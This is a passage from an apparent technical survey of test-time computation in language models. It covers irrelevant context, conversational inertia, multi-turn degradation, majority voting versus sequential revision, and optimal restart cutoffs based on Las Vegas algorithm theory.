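| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model reasoned for less time and scored lower. Most of the missing reasoning was checking. In Qwen3-32B's chains on easier problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that the added text shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. They also removed the last 64 tokens from these chains and had the model regenerate them. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the problem stood alone, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded it.

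Shorter reasoning does not always hurt, because models often waste much of their thinking. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered graduate-level science questions after an unrelated question, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. Shorter reasoning also does not account for all of the harm. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small Olmo model to reason for its usual length despite irrelevant text, but its score on MATH problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when the context included 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

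They also tested whether removing the irrelevant text helps after a model has already written its reasoning. They took the chains written after the Shakespeare extract, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the model continue with the extract either kept or deleted. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.3% with the extract and 71.8% without it, close to the 72.7% it scored on fresh attempts at the bare problems. Qwen3.5-27B improved much less, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Its fresh attempts scored 74.5%, but used about 45% more tokens than continuing the old reasoning with the extract deleted.

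### Agents that copy themselves

An agent's context fills with its own earlier actions, which can act as examples for the next one. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that a model writing, for instance, the tenth token of a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position of its previous replies. Attention to the model's own replies also grew as the run got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed roughly level. The researchers call the resulting tendency to imitate earlier turns conversational inertia.

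One study compared ways of managing the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks and web shopping. One method let the history grow to 12 rounds and then deleted all but the latest round. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 68.9 with this periodic clearing. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.3 to 59.2, and GPT-4o-mini from 64.6 to 71.1. But GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on the household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and on web shopping (45.5 against 39.8). All three are small models, and they acted without long reasoning.

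Clearing also shortens the context and deletes old errors, so these scores can't show how much of the harm comes from imitation. A better test is to train a model to imitate less while keeping its history long. Wan and colleagues trained models to prefer the actions they would take with a short history. Qwen3-8B's score with its full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama's fell from 48.3 to 47.9. Imitation may explain part of the harm to Qwen, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

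### Conversations that go wrong

Ordinary conversations can also leave a model with a misleading history. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for coding, maths, writing and other tasks into pieces. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when a simulated user revealed the pieces one at a time than when the model received the original instruction. Receiving all the pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the splitting accounts for little of the drop.

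The models' consistency declined more than their ability. On a given task, a model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that solution after the user supplied the missing facts.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The finding that thinking removes self-conditioning may not carry over to these conversations. A model can calculate a running sum without relying on its old answers, but an assumption in an old reply can look like one of the user's requirements. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models' replies were about a third longer than the other models', and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

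On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave the information gradually, 76.6% when the user then repeated all of it at the end, and 90.9% when it received the same information in a new conversation. The 14-point gap between the last two scores is a direct estimate of the harm from leaving the old conversation in the context. If anything, the estimate is too low, because the model in the old conversation had already had several chances to answer correctly.

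Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop persists when models can retrieve documents, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users changed their requests partway through.

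In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and examined whether the models' own replies made them perform worse. Giving the models information gradually lowered their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 for Luna and 0.16 for Grok, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4o. The researchers then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%.

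The improvement did not come from shortening the context. In a smaller comparison, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply, and the gain was almost identical. Any second try would have turned some failures into successes, but on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the old replies worked much better than regenerating the final answer with the history intact.

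Removing every reply does not always help, however. It helped most on tasks that required calls to software functions but lowered performance on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained usable code. It also lowered the average score of DeepSeek V3.2. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result, 10.8% made it worse and the rest changed nothing. How recent a reply was did not predict whether removing it would help, and Li and colleagues offer no tested method for identifying the harmful replies in advance.

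### Damage outside the context

Clearing a context does not remove mistakes that the model has already saved elsewhere. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models edit documents from 52 fields, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merge them again. Each edit took place in a new session that contained only the current documents and one instruction.

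After 20 edits, the documents were 80.9% similar to the originals for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. These were leading models in early 2026, though stronger ones have since replaced them. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a document's score fell by at least 10 points in one pair of edits. The exception was Python files, which 17 of the 19 models tested preserved almost perfectly.

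The losses did not speed up as they would if each error made the next more likely. GPT-5.4's documents had a 94.3% match after two edits. If each later pair of edits had done proportionally the same damage, the match after 20 edits would have been about 56%, but it was 71.5%. The comparison is rough because fragile documents may lose most of their content early.

Irrelevant files did more harm the longer the work went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Each session had a clean conversation history but still included the irrelevant files, and the damage stayed in the document.

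A clean context therefore removes the old conversation's length, its irrelevant text and the record of the model's mistakes, at least until new text builds up. The model still has some chance of error on each step, and the software may load the same irrelevant files again. A mistake that has already reached a document or a handoff note also remains until someone or something finds and corrects it, or the work goes back to a version from before the mistake.

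## Are many separate attempts better than one long one?

A mistake in one attempt can't mislead the next if each attempt starts with only the original question in its context. But separate attempts can't build on each other's progress either, and the software has to choose one final answer. Whether they beat a single long attempt depends heavily on why the model gets answers wrong and how the software chooses.

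### What voting can fix

Self-consistency, the voting method that Wang and colleagues introduced, needs no extra training or second model, but it helps only if the model is right often enough.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt independently has probability $p$ of being right. The majority of five attempts is then right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

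A model that is right 60% of the time reaches about 68% with five votes, while one that is right 40% of the time drops to about 32%. More votes move accuracy further in the same direction, to about 85% and 15% with 25 votes. Two votes don't change accuracy, because they either agree or tie.

In the 40% case, there is still a 92% chance that at least one of the five attempts is right. A verifier that recognised the right answer would therefore raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 92% on a question where voting lowers it.

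Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win a vote among attempts just by being more common than any single wrong one. If a model solves an AIME problem on 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer will win, given enough attempts. It will lose if 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer.

Voting therefore removes random errors, but not errors that most attempts share. A model's average score doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Suppose two models both score 60% on a set of two-option questions. One has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, so five votes raise its score to 68%. The other always gets the same 60% of the questions right, so voting doesn't change its score.

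### Do errors become more random as reasoning gets longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

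We can relate this to voting by scoring each attempt at a two-option question 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.4$, these are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.24. Averaging $E$ independent attempts reduces the variance to $0.24/E$ but does not change the bias. The average approaches 0.4, which is below one half, so a majority vote becomes more likely to be wrong as attempts are added. Of the two models that scored 60%, the one with a 60% chance on every question has an error-incoherence of 60%, and the one that never changes its answers has zero.

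Hägele and colleagues mainly measured error using the probability the model gave to each option, but they found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Incoherence was higher on the multiple-choice questions that took the models longer. It was also higher on the tasks that took more actions in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues to fix.

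To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at their median length. Errors were still clearly more random in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same in both. This suggests that voting would help more with the long attempts than with the short ones, though they did not test that.

Incoherence fell slightly with larger reasoning budgets for every model except Sonnet 4, so making a model think longer doesn't necessarily make its errors more random. Perhaps the attempts that happen to run long are the ones in which the model tries several approaches and could end on any of them.

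They also averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini on GPQA, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias did not change. Independent samples from any model would behave this way, so the result reveals little about o4-mini in particular. More usefully, they found that as the Qwen3 models got larger, their remaining errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions tended to become more random, although the trend was noisy. If that holds for the much stronger models of late 2026, which the study did not cover, voting should stay useful on hard questions even as accuracy rises.

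### Choosing among finished attempts

Code is easier to check than most answers because it can be run. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming-contest problems to five inexpensive models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote three programs per problem, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing one. Each problem comes with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, but the score depends on hidden tests.

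| Program submitted | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The only program, with one attempt per problem | 419 |
| The one the model chose after reading all three | 376 |
| The model's choice, or the first program if it made no valid choice | 437 |
| The one that passed the most public examples | 453 |
| A correct one whenever there was one | 457 |

Letting the model choose among three programs did worse than making a single attempt, mainly because the model often failed to return a valid choice. Keeping the first program in those cases made the method better than a single attempt. Choosing by running the public examples worked better still, and cost 12% to 49% less than asking the model. In most cases all three programs were correct, so the choice didn't matter. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs, choosing by the public examples gave a correct program 94 times.

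The maths problems had no such check. Over 292 sets of three answers, letting the model choose, with the same fallback, gave 186 right answers, and a majority vote gave 182. That difference could easily be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Qwen3-Next-80B found the right answer to 38 of the 60 maths problems but submitted it for only 30. With a single attempt, it solved 31.

Switching to a better model may be a cheaper way to get the same gain as making several attempts. Making three attempts and choosing one answer raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 52 of the 60 maths problems, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in one attempt each, at $0.103 per problem. Flash would have cost slightly less than Opus at DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as much. Yang and colleagues ran Opus only once per problem, so their results don't show how much it would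 gain from more attempts.

### Separate attempts against repeated revision

The alternative is to spend the extra tokens on one growing text. Most experiments do this by telling the model to reconsider an answer it has already reached. Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. If a model starts with accuracy $p$, repairs a fraction $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

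$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d,$$

so revision helps only while $p < r/(r+d)$. A model that repairs 8% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones gains from revision if its accuracy is below 67%, and loses if it is above.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested revision on 90 AIME problems. They used two early open reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO, and three models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, the largest being R1-32B. They let each model finish, removed its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and repeated this for 40 steps. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest R1 model. For the other three, it rose over the early revisions and then fluctuated. Each model changed wrong answers to right ones in fewer than 10% of cases, and the two larger R1 models kept their original wrong answer at least 70% of the time.

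For the same number of generated tokens, separate attempts gave much higher coverage than revisions. The accuracy comparison is less clear. Forty revisions only roughly tripled the length of the text, so an equal-token comparison is with about three separate attempts, which is too few for voting to help much. Revision improved R1-32B's accuracy until the total reached about 10,000 tokens. But voting keeps improving accuracy after revision stops helping. R1-32B scored about 60% with two votes, which is no better than one attempt, and 73% with sixteen. QwQ rose from 42% to 51%.

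*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He et al., 2025) tested much shorter attempts. The researchers filled in R1-32B's thinking section with a sentence saying it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to writing its solution. On theorems in the formal language Lean, where a proof checker can identify correct proofs, many such attempts in parallel matched the accuracy of full thinking with a quarter of the tokens and in a seventh of the time. On olympiad maths problems, with no verifier, the parallel attempts scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single full chain. The parallel attempts took a ninth of the time, but time was measured by the longest attempt, so they may have used more tokens in total.

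Short attempts did less well on AIME 2024. With a limit of 3,500 tokens each, at least one attempt was correct on 77% of the problems, but the best method of choosing among them got only 50% right. In Zeng's tests, R1-32B got about 60% with single attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. One long chain was probably better than many short ones here, though the comparison is rough because Zeng's tests also included problems from 2022 and 2023.

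Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that revising one attempt almost always beat making several separate ones. They tested five open models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Kimi K2, on AIME and GPQA. Each model either made three, six or nine separate attempts, or made one attempt and then revised it repeatedly with all its earlier work in the context. The final answer was chosen by a vote among the separate attempts or among the answers from each revision step. Revision won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six steps of revision and 30.0% with six separate attempts.

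The token limit probably explains much of that gap. Each attempt or revision could use up to 4,096 tokens, which is very little for an AIME problem. A separate attempt that hits the limit may end without an answer, and the next one starts over. A revision can continue from where the last step stopped, so six steps amount to one chain of up to 24,576 tokens. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B stayed at 40% to 43% whether it made three, six or nine separate attempts, which is what we would expect if most of its attempts at the harder problems hit the limit.

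Counting only generated tokens also favours revision, because the count leaves out the earlier steps that each new step rereads. Over six steps, this rereading can add up to 61,440 tokens, although caching can reduce the computation needed for much of it. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper's tables also give different values for several of the GPT-OSS scores, in two cases by ten points. With the alternative figures, revision is still ahead or level in all 30 comparisons they cover.

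*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) is a better test of revision itself, because its attempts were much longer. A model trained with reinforcement learning solved about 34% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt of roughly 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, separate attempts reached about 45%, and repeated rounds of checking and refining reached about 49%. The gains from refining eventually levelled off. Combining the methods worked best, with 16 rounds of refinement in each of up to 16 separate threads.

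Yang and colleagues also allowed long attempts, of up to 131,072 tokens. One round of criticism and revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 to 48 of the 60 maths problems and lowered Qwen3-Next-80B from 31 to 30. Separate attempts raised Flash to 52 but cost nearly twice as much as the revision. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks that involved operating apps when it worked normally, and 55 when it had to review its work after every two steps.

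| Study | Budget | What "sequential" meant | How the separate attempts produced one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Generated tokens | Up to 40 prompted revisions, keeping the last answer | Majority vote |
| Ma and colleagues | Token limit per attempt, and waiting time | One normal chain of thought | Proof checker, model confidence or majority vote |
| Sharma and Chopra | Limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt or revision | Two to eight revisions, then a vote among the steps | Weighted vote |
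| Yang and colleagues | Limit of four times one attempt, with every call charged | One critique and one revision | Model's choice, public examples or majority vote |

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When a limit cuts attempts off before they finish, continuing works much better than restarting. When attempts have room to finish, the small models of 2025 gained little from revising their answers and more from voting across separate attempts. Revising did moderately better in the programming study, so the result may also depend on the task and on how developers trained the model. None of these studies compared the two methods on the strongest models of late 2026.

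### Problems that need a long chain

Even with a perfect verifier, separate attempts use a lot of computation on problems the model rarely solves. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, the model needs about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of getting at least one right answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation, so the model has to put more work into each answer.

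*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that short attempts can be almost useless on certain puzzles about networks. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is connected to the start, and the model has to find out which, so a guess is right half the time.

In the simplest version, the network consists of two separate paths with $L$ links each. The start is at one end of one path, and the destinations are at the far ends of both. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat each step of reasoning as a query that reveals the neighbours of one point. Following the path from the start takes $L-1$ queries and always gives the answer. With $(L-2)/2$ queries or fewer, the model can do no better than guess, whichever points it queries.

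Each query reveals at most two links. A short attempt makes so few queries that, at some position along the paths, the links on both paths remain unseen. Swapping the far ends of the two paths at that position would change the right answer but nothing the model has seen. Each short attempt is therefore no better than a coin toss, and voting across many of them doesn't improve the odds.

A second version gives the model more steps than the shortest route requires. The route has $d$ stages, and at each one the model can take a branch of length $l$ or one twice as long. It can only explore outwards from the start and can't tell the branches apart in advance, so a stage takes at least $1.5l$ steps on average. To finish in clearly fewer than $1.5ld$ steps, the model has to pick the shorter branch at unusually many stages, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The chance of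 picking it at 20 stages in a row, for example, is about one in a million. But a single attempt with a little more than $2ld$ steps will almost certainly succeed. Shortening each attempt by not much more than a quarter can therefore require exponentially many extra attempts.

These proofs assume that a chain of thought works like a series of such queries. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct proof of this for real models. They also prove a theorem without that assumption, but it covers only attempts whose length stays fixed as the problem grows.

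That theorem rests on the structure of transformers, the architecture behind these models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token. Running many short attempts side by side and counting their votes adds a lot of computation but hardly any more sequential steps, so the combined system can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A long chain escapes this limit because the model feeds each token back into its context, which adds another round of operations. With enough tokens, the model can search the network systematically. The theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory, as complexity theorists generally believe.

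Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through graphs with forks and dead ends. On the largest graphs, a model trained to write the shortest route never produced a valid route, while a model trained to search and backtrack always did. On a similar puzzle, R1-32B, Qwen3-32B and s1-32B did little better than guessing until they had about a thousand tokens to reason with. Extra attempts became useful after that, and once each chain of reasoning was long enough, adding attempts was a better use of compute than lengthening them.

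In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. Several people could share the work of solving an easy Sudoku, because many of the blanks can be filled independently. In a hard one, each entry depends on others, so extra helpers would mostly have to wait.

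A problem is called "inherently serial" if solving it with circuits of reasonable size requires depth that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The network puzzles don't meet this definition, because circuits of reasonable size can solve them with depth that grows more slowly. Short attempts fail on these puzzles only because a transformer's depth stays fixed as the puzzles get larger.

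Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition concerns the worst case, and that most instances in practice may still allow a parallel solution. They also note that an approximate answer may be good enough. For some harder problems, they add, the obstacle is the total amount of computation, whether it runs in parallel or in sequence.

The theorems and the hypothesis both imply that an attempt can be too short to succeed, but not that a model should extend an attempt that was already long enough rather than start another of the same length.

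### Better ways to count votes

A majority vote gives a lucky guess as much weight as a careful derivation. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) weights each vote by how stable the answer is. The method cuts a finished chain of thought at 75% of its length, has the model generate the rest again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. In the version that worked best on the hardest problems, an answer that appears both times gets a full vote, and an answer that appears only once gets an eighth of a vote.

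Models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. On olympiad-level science questions, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

This can rescue some questions on which plain voting fails. Suppose there are two possible answers, and write $r_C$ and $r_W$ for the rates at which the model reproduces right and wrong ones. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same partial vote and they cancel out. Only the reproduced answers matter, so with enough attempts the right answer wins if $p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W$, or

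$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, the model would need to be right only about 25% of the time to win the vote, instead of more than 50%. A model that is right 40% of the time would therefore win. The real threshold is probably higher on hard questions, because the models reproduced their right answers less often on those.

Iwase and colleagues also measured how many tokens each method needed to reach 99% of plain voting's improvement over a single attempt. Their method typically needed 4.6 times fewer, even counting the rewritten endings. The method didn't help Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single attempts already scored 90% and plain voting reached 97%. They tested five open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters.

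Zeng and colleagues used length instead, because wrong chains tend to be longer. They divided each answer's vote count by the logarithm of the average length of the chains that gave it. With 16 attempts on AIME, this raised R1-32B's score only from 72.9% to 73.8% and lowered QwQ's from 51.3% to 50.9%, although they describe the improvement as substantial. It was more useful with two attempts, where an ordinary vote can't break a tie. Choosing the shorter chain then raised R1-32B's score from 59.8% to 62.2%.

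Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, 2026) trained a small program to rank the candidate answers. The ranking is based on how often each answer appears, how similar it is to the other answers, and how closely the chains that lead to it agree. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, Llama-3.1-8B did better with 18 attempts and this ranking than with 99 attempts and a plain vote. With 99 attempts each, ranking raised accuracy over voting by about 7% on PopQA and 4% on MATH problems. The ranker needs training questions with known answers. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small, older model, so these gains may not carry over to models that already reason at length.

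## When does starting over save computation?

The comparisons so far fixed the number and length of the attempts in advance. The software can instead abandon an attempt that has run too long and start another. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out when this saves computation in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm is a program whose running time depends on chance but which always detects a correct answer when it finds one.

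### The cost of one success

Let $T$ be the number of tokens an attempt needs to succeed, and let the software abandon any attempt that reaches a cutoff of $c$ tokens. An attempt costs $T$ tokens if it succeeds in time and $c$ if it doesn't, which averages out at $E[\min(T,c)]$. It succeeds with probability $P(T \le c)$, so the software needs $1/P(T \le c)$ attempts on average. Multiplying the two gives

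$$\text{expected tokens per success} = \frac{E[\min(T,c)]}{P(T \le c)}.$$

If half of all attempts succeed at 2,000 tokens and the rest never do, a cutoff of 32,000 tokens is very wasteful. The average attempt uses 17,000 tokens and only half succeed, so each success takes 34,000 tokens on average. With a cutoff of 2,000 tokens, each success takes an average of 4,000.

Restarting saves no computation if the chance of success is the same at every token. If that chance is $\lambda$, an attempt with cutoff $c$ uses $P(T \le c)/\lambda$ tokens on average, where $T$ is the number of tokens needed to succeed. Dividing by the attempt's chance of success, $P(T \le c)$, gives $1/\lambda$ tokens per success for any cutoff. At one chance in 10,000 per token, a success takes 10,000 tokens on average, with or without restarts.

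And if every attempt needs 10,000 tokens, a cutoff of 5,000 never succeeds, however many attempts the software makes.

### Attempts that almost never end

Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, studied programs that solve planning and scheduling problems by making choices and backtracking out of dead ends. They made the programs break near-ties between choices at random, so that the same problem took a different time on each run. For one problem, about moving packages between cities, they tried a range of cutoffs:

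| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeeded | Average backtracks per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | over 300,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

More than 99% of attempts were abandoned at the best cutoff, and with the cutoff set at 4 instead of 16, each success took about 80 times as much computation. Restarting helped less on a block-stacking puzzle, where randomising and restarting cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

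The large savings come from what statisticians call a heavy tail. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000), a program tried 10,000 times to complete the same partly filled grid. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still going after 100,000. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of runs still unfinished at time $x$ falls roughly as

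$$P(T > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, running four times as long only halves the share of unfinished runs, and the average running time is infinite. Restarts remove this heavy tail, because the chance that $n$ attempts all fail, each cut off after $c$, is $P(T>c)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

### Choosing a cutoff

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if you know the distribution of $T$, no strategy beats repeating a single well-chosen cutoff. If you don't know it, they recommend attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every second attempt of a given length is followed by one twice as long.

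With a unit of 1,000 tokens, the schedule's first seven attempts are four of 1,000 tokens, two of 2,000 and one of 4,000, so each length gets 4,000 of the 12,000 tokens. Because the schedule divides its tokens evenly, it never spends too small a share on lengths near the best one. If the best cutoff would use $L$ tokens per success, the schedule uses at most a constant times $L \log L$, and no other schedule can guarantee much better without knowing the distribution. But the constant is large, so the guarantee is little use to someone who can run only five attempts.

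Restarting may also have a cost of its own, such as rereading a long prompt or rebuilding an agent's workspace. Nikitin and Belan (2023), in *Constructing efficient strategies for the process optimization by restart*, give a simple test that allows for this. Let $m$ be the median running time, $\bar{T}$ the mean, and $t$ the average cost of starting an attempt. Restarting at the median is sure to help if

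$$m < \frac{\bar{T} - t}{2}.$$

Suppose the software stops any attempt that reaches the median length, $m$ tokens, and starts again. At least half the attempts finish by then, so it needs at most two on average. If starting an attempt takes $t$ tokens, the average total is at most $2(m+t)$, compared with $\bar{T}+t$ without restarts, where $\bar{T}$ is the mean length. With a median of 3,000 tokens, a mean of 10,000 and 1,000 to start each attempt, restarting lowers the average total from 11,000 tokens to 8,000 or less. If starting takes 5,000 tokens, the upper limit with restarts is 16,000, compared with an average of 15,000 without them, so restarting at the median is no longer guaranteed to save tokens, although another cutoff might still help.

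### How long do reasoning models take?

Some reasoning models appear to resemble the example in which half the attempts never succeed. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, gave 200 AIME problems to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. It finished 56.5% of them, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. It was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the other 43.5%, and got only 11.5% of those right. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three models. Their solution lengths had a long tail and a spike near the 32,000-token limit, where the models tended to repeat themselves until they were cut off.

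Oladri and colleagues ran each problem once, with the model always picking its most probable token, so their results don't let us tell whether a second attempt at an unfinished problem would have finished. When they repeated the whole experiment, the model finished 124 problems instead of 113, evidently because small differences in the computation changed some of the texts. But it still got only 117 right, compared with 119 the first time.

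Mixing easy and hard problems can make restarts look useful when they aren't. Suppose a model has a constant 10% chance of solving an easy problem with each thousand tokens, and a constant 0.1% chance of solving a hard one. On a set with equal numbers of each, its success rate on the unsolved problems starts at about 5% per thousand tokens. After 30,000 tokens, nearly all the unsolved problems are hard, and the rate has fallen to about 0.5%. Restarting gains nothing on any of these problems, because the chance of solving each one stays constant, but the falling overall rate can make an early cutoff look useful.

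Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar point about how often agents fail. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and some researchers took the shape of this decline to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same shape. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ.

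When the variation does lie between problems, it is better to try a different problem after a failure. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a large pool on 50% of its attempts and the other half on 1%. Working on each problem until it is solved takes an average of 51 attempts per solution. Moving on after every failure takes about four, as long as untried problems remain. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) proves that moving on after every failed attempt is the best policy for any mixture of difficulties. This policy is useful to someone with thousands of problems to get through, but not to someone who needs the answer to a particular problem.

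The distribution for a single problem has to come from repeated attempts at that problem, and it may still differ greatly between models. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) plotted success against budget for individual problems and found that one model's failures disappeared with a larger budget while another's persisted.

### Tokens already spent

A cutoff is a rule set before the attempts begin. Often the software instead faces one half-finished attempt and a limited number of remaining tokens. The tokens already spent are gone whatever it does next. If the total budget is $B$ and the prefix has used $t$ of it, the software should continue when

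$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{prefix},\, B-t) > P(\text{success} \mid \text{restart},\, B-t).$$

Suppose a model has a budget of 10,000 tokens and has used 4,000 on the current prefix. If it continues from this prefix, it has a 45% chance of success with the remaining 6,000 tokens. Restarting would have a 55% chance with the full 10,000 tokens, but only a 40% chance with the 6,000 that remain, so the model should continue.

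The prefix wasn't worth generating, since the chance of success was 55% before the model wrote it and is 45% now. But a restart can't recover the 4,000 tokens already used, so this is no reason to abandon the attempt.

People can easily confuse the two comparisons and discard a below-average prefix that is worth continuing. A fresh attempt with 10,000 tokens is equivalent to a random 4,000-token prefix followed by 6,000 more tokens, so if no attempt finishes in the first 4,000, the average prefix must have a 55% chance of success. The prefix in the example is well below this average but still worth continuing. Experiments that measure the value of prefixes by restarting models partway through a problem can lead to opposite recommendations, depending on the token budget they allow for the restart.

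The right choice also depends on how many tokens remain. Suppose half of all attempts begin with a hopeless approach, and the other half succeed after exactly 10,000 tokens. The current attempt has used 5,000 tokens and looks unpromising, with a 30% chance of being on a good approach. With 5,000 tokens left, the model should continue, because a restart could not finish. With 10,000 left, it should restart, because a new attempt has a 50% chance of success and the current one has only 30%. With 15,000 left, it should finish the current attempt and restart only if that fails, which gives a 65% chance of success overall. This last plan requires a way to detect that the first attempt failed.

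### Continuing and restarting on olympiad proofs

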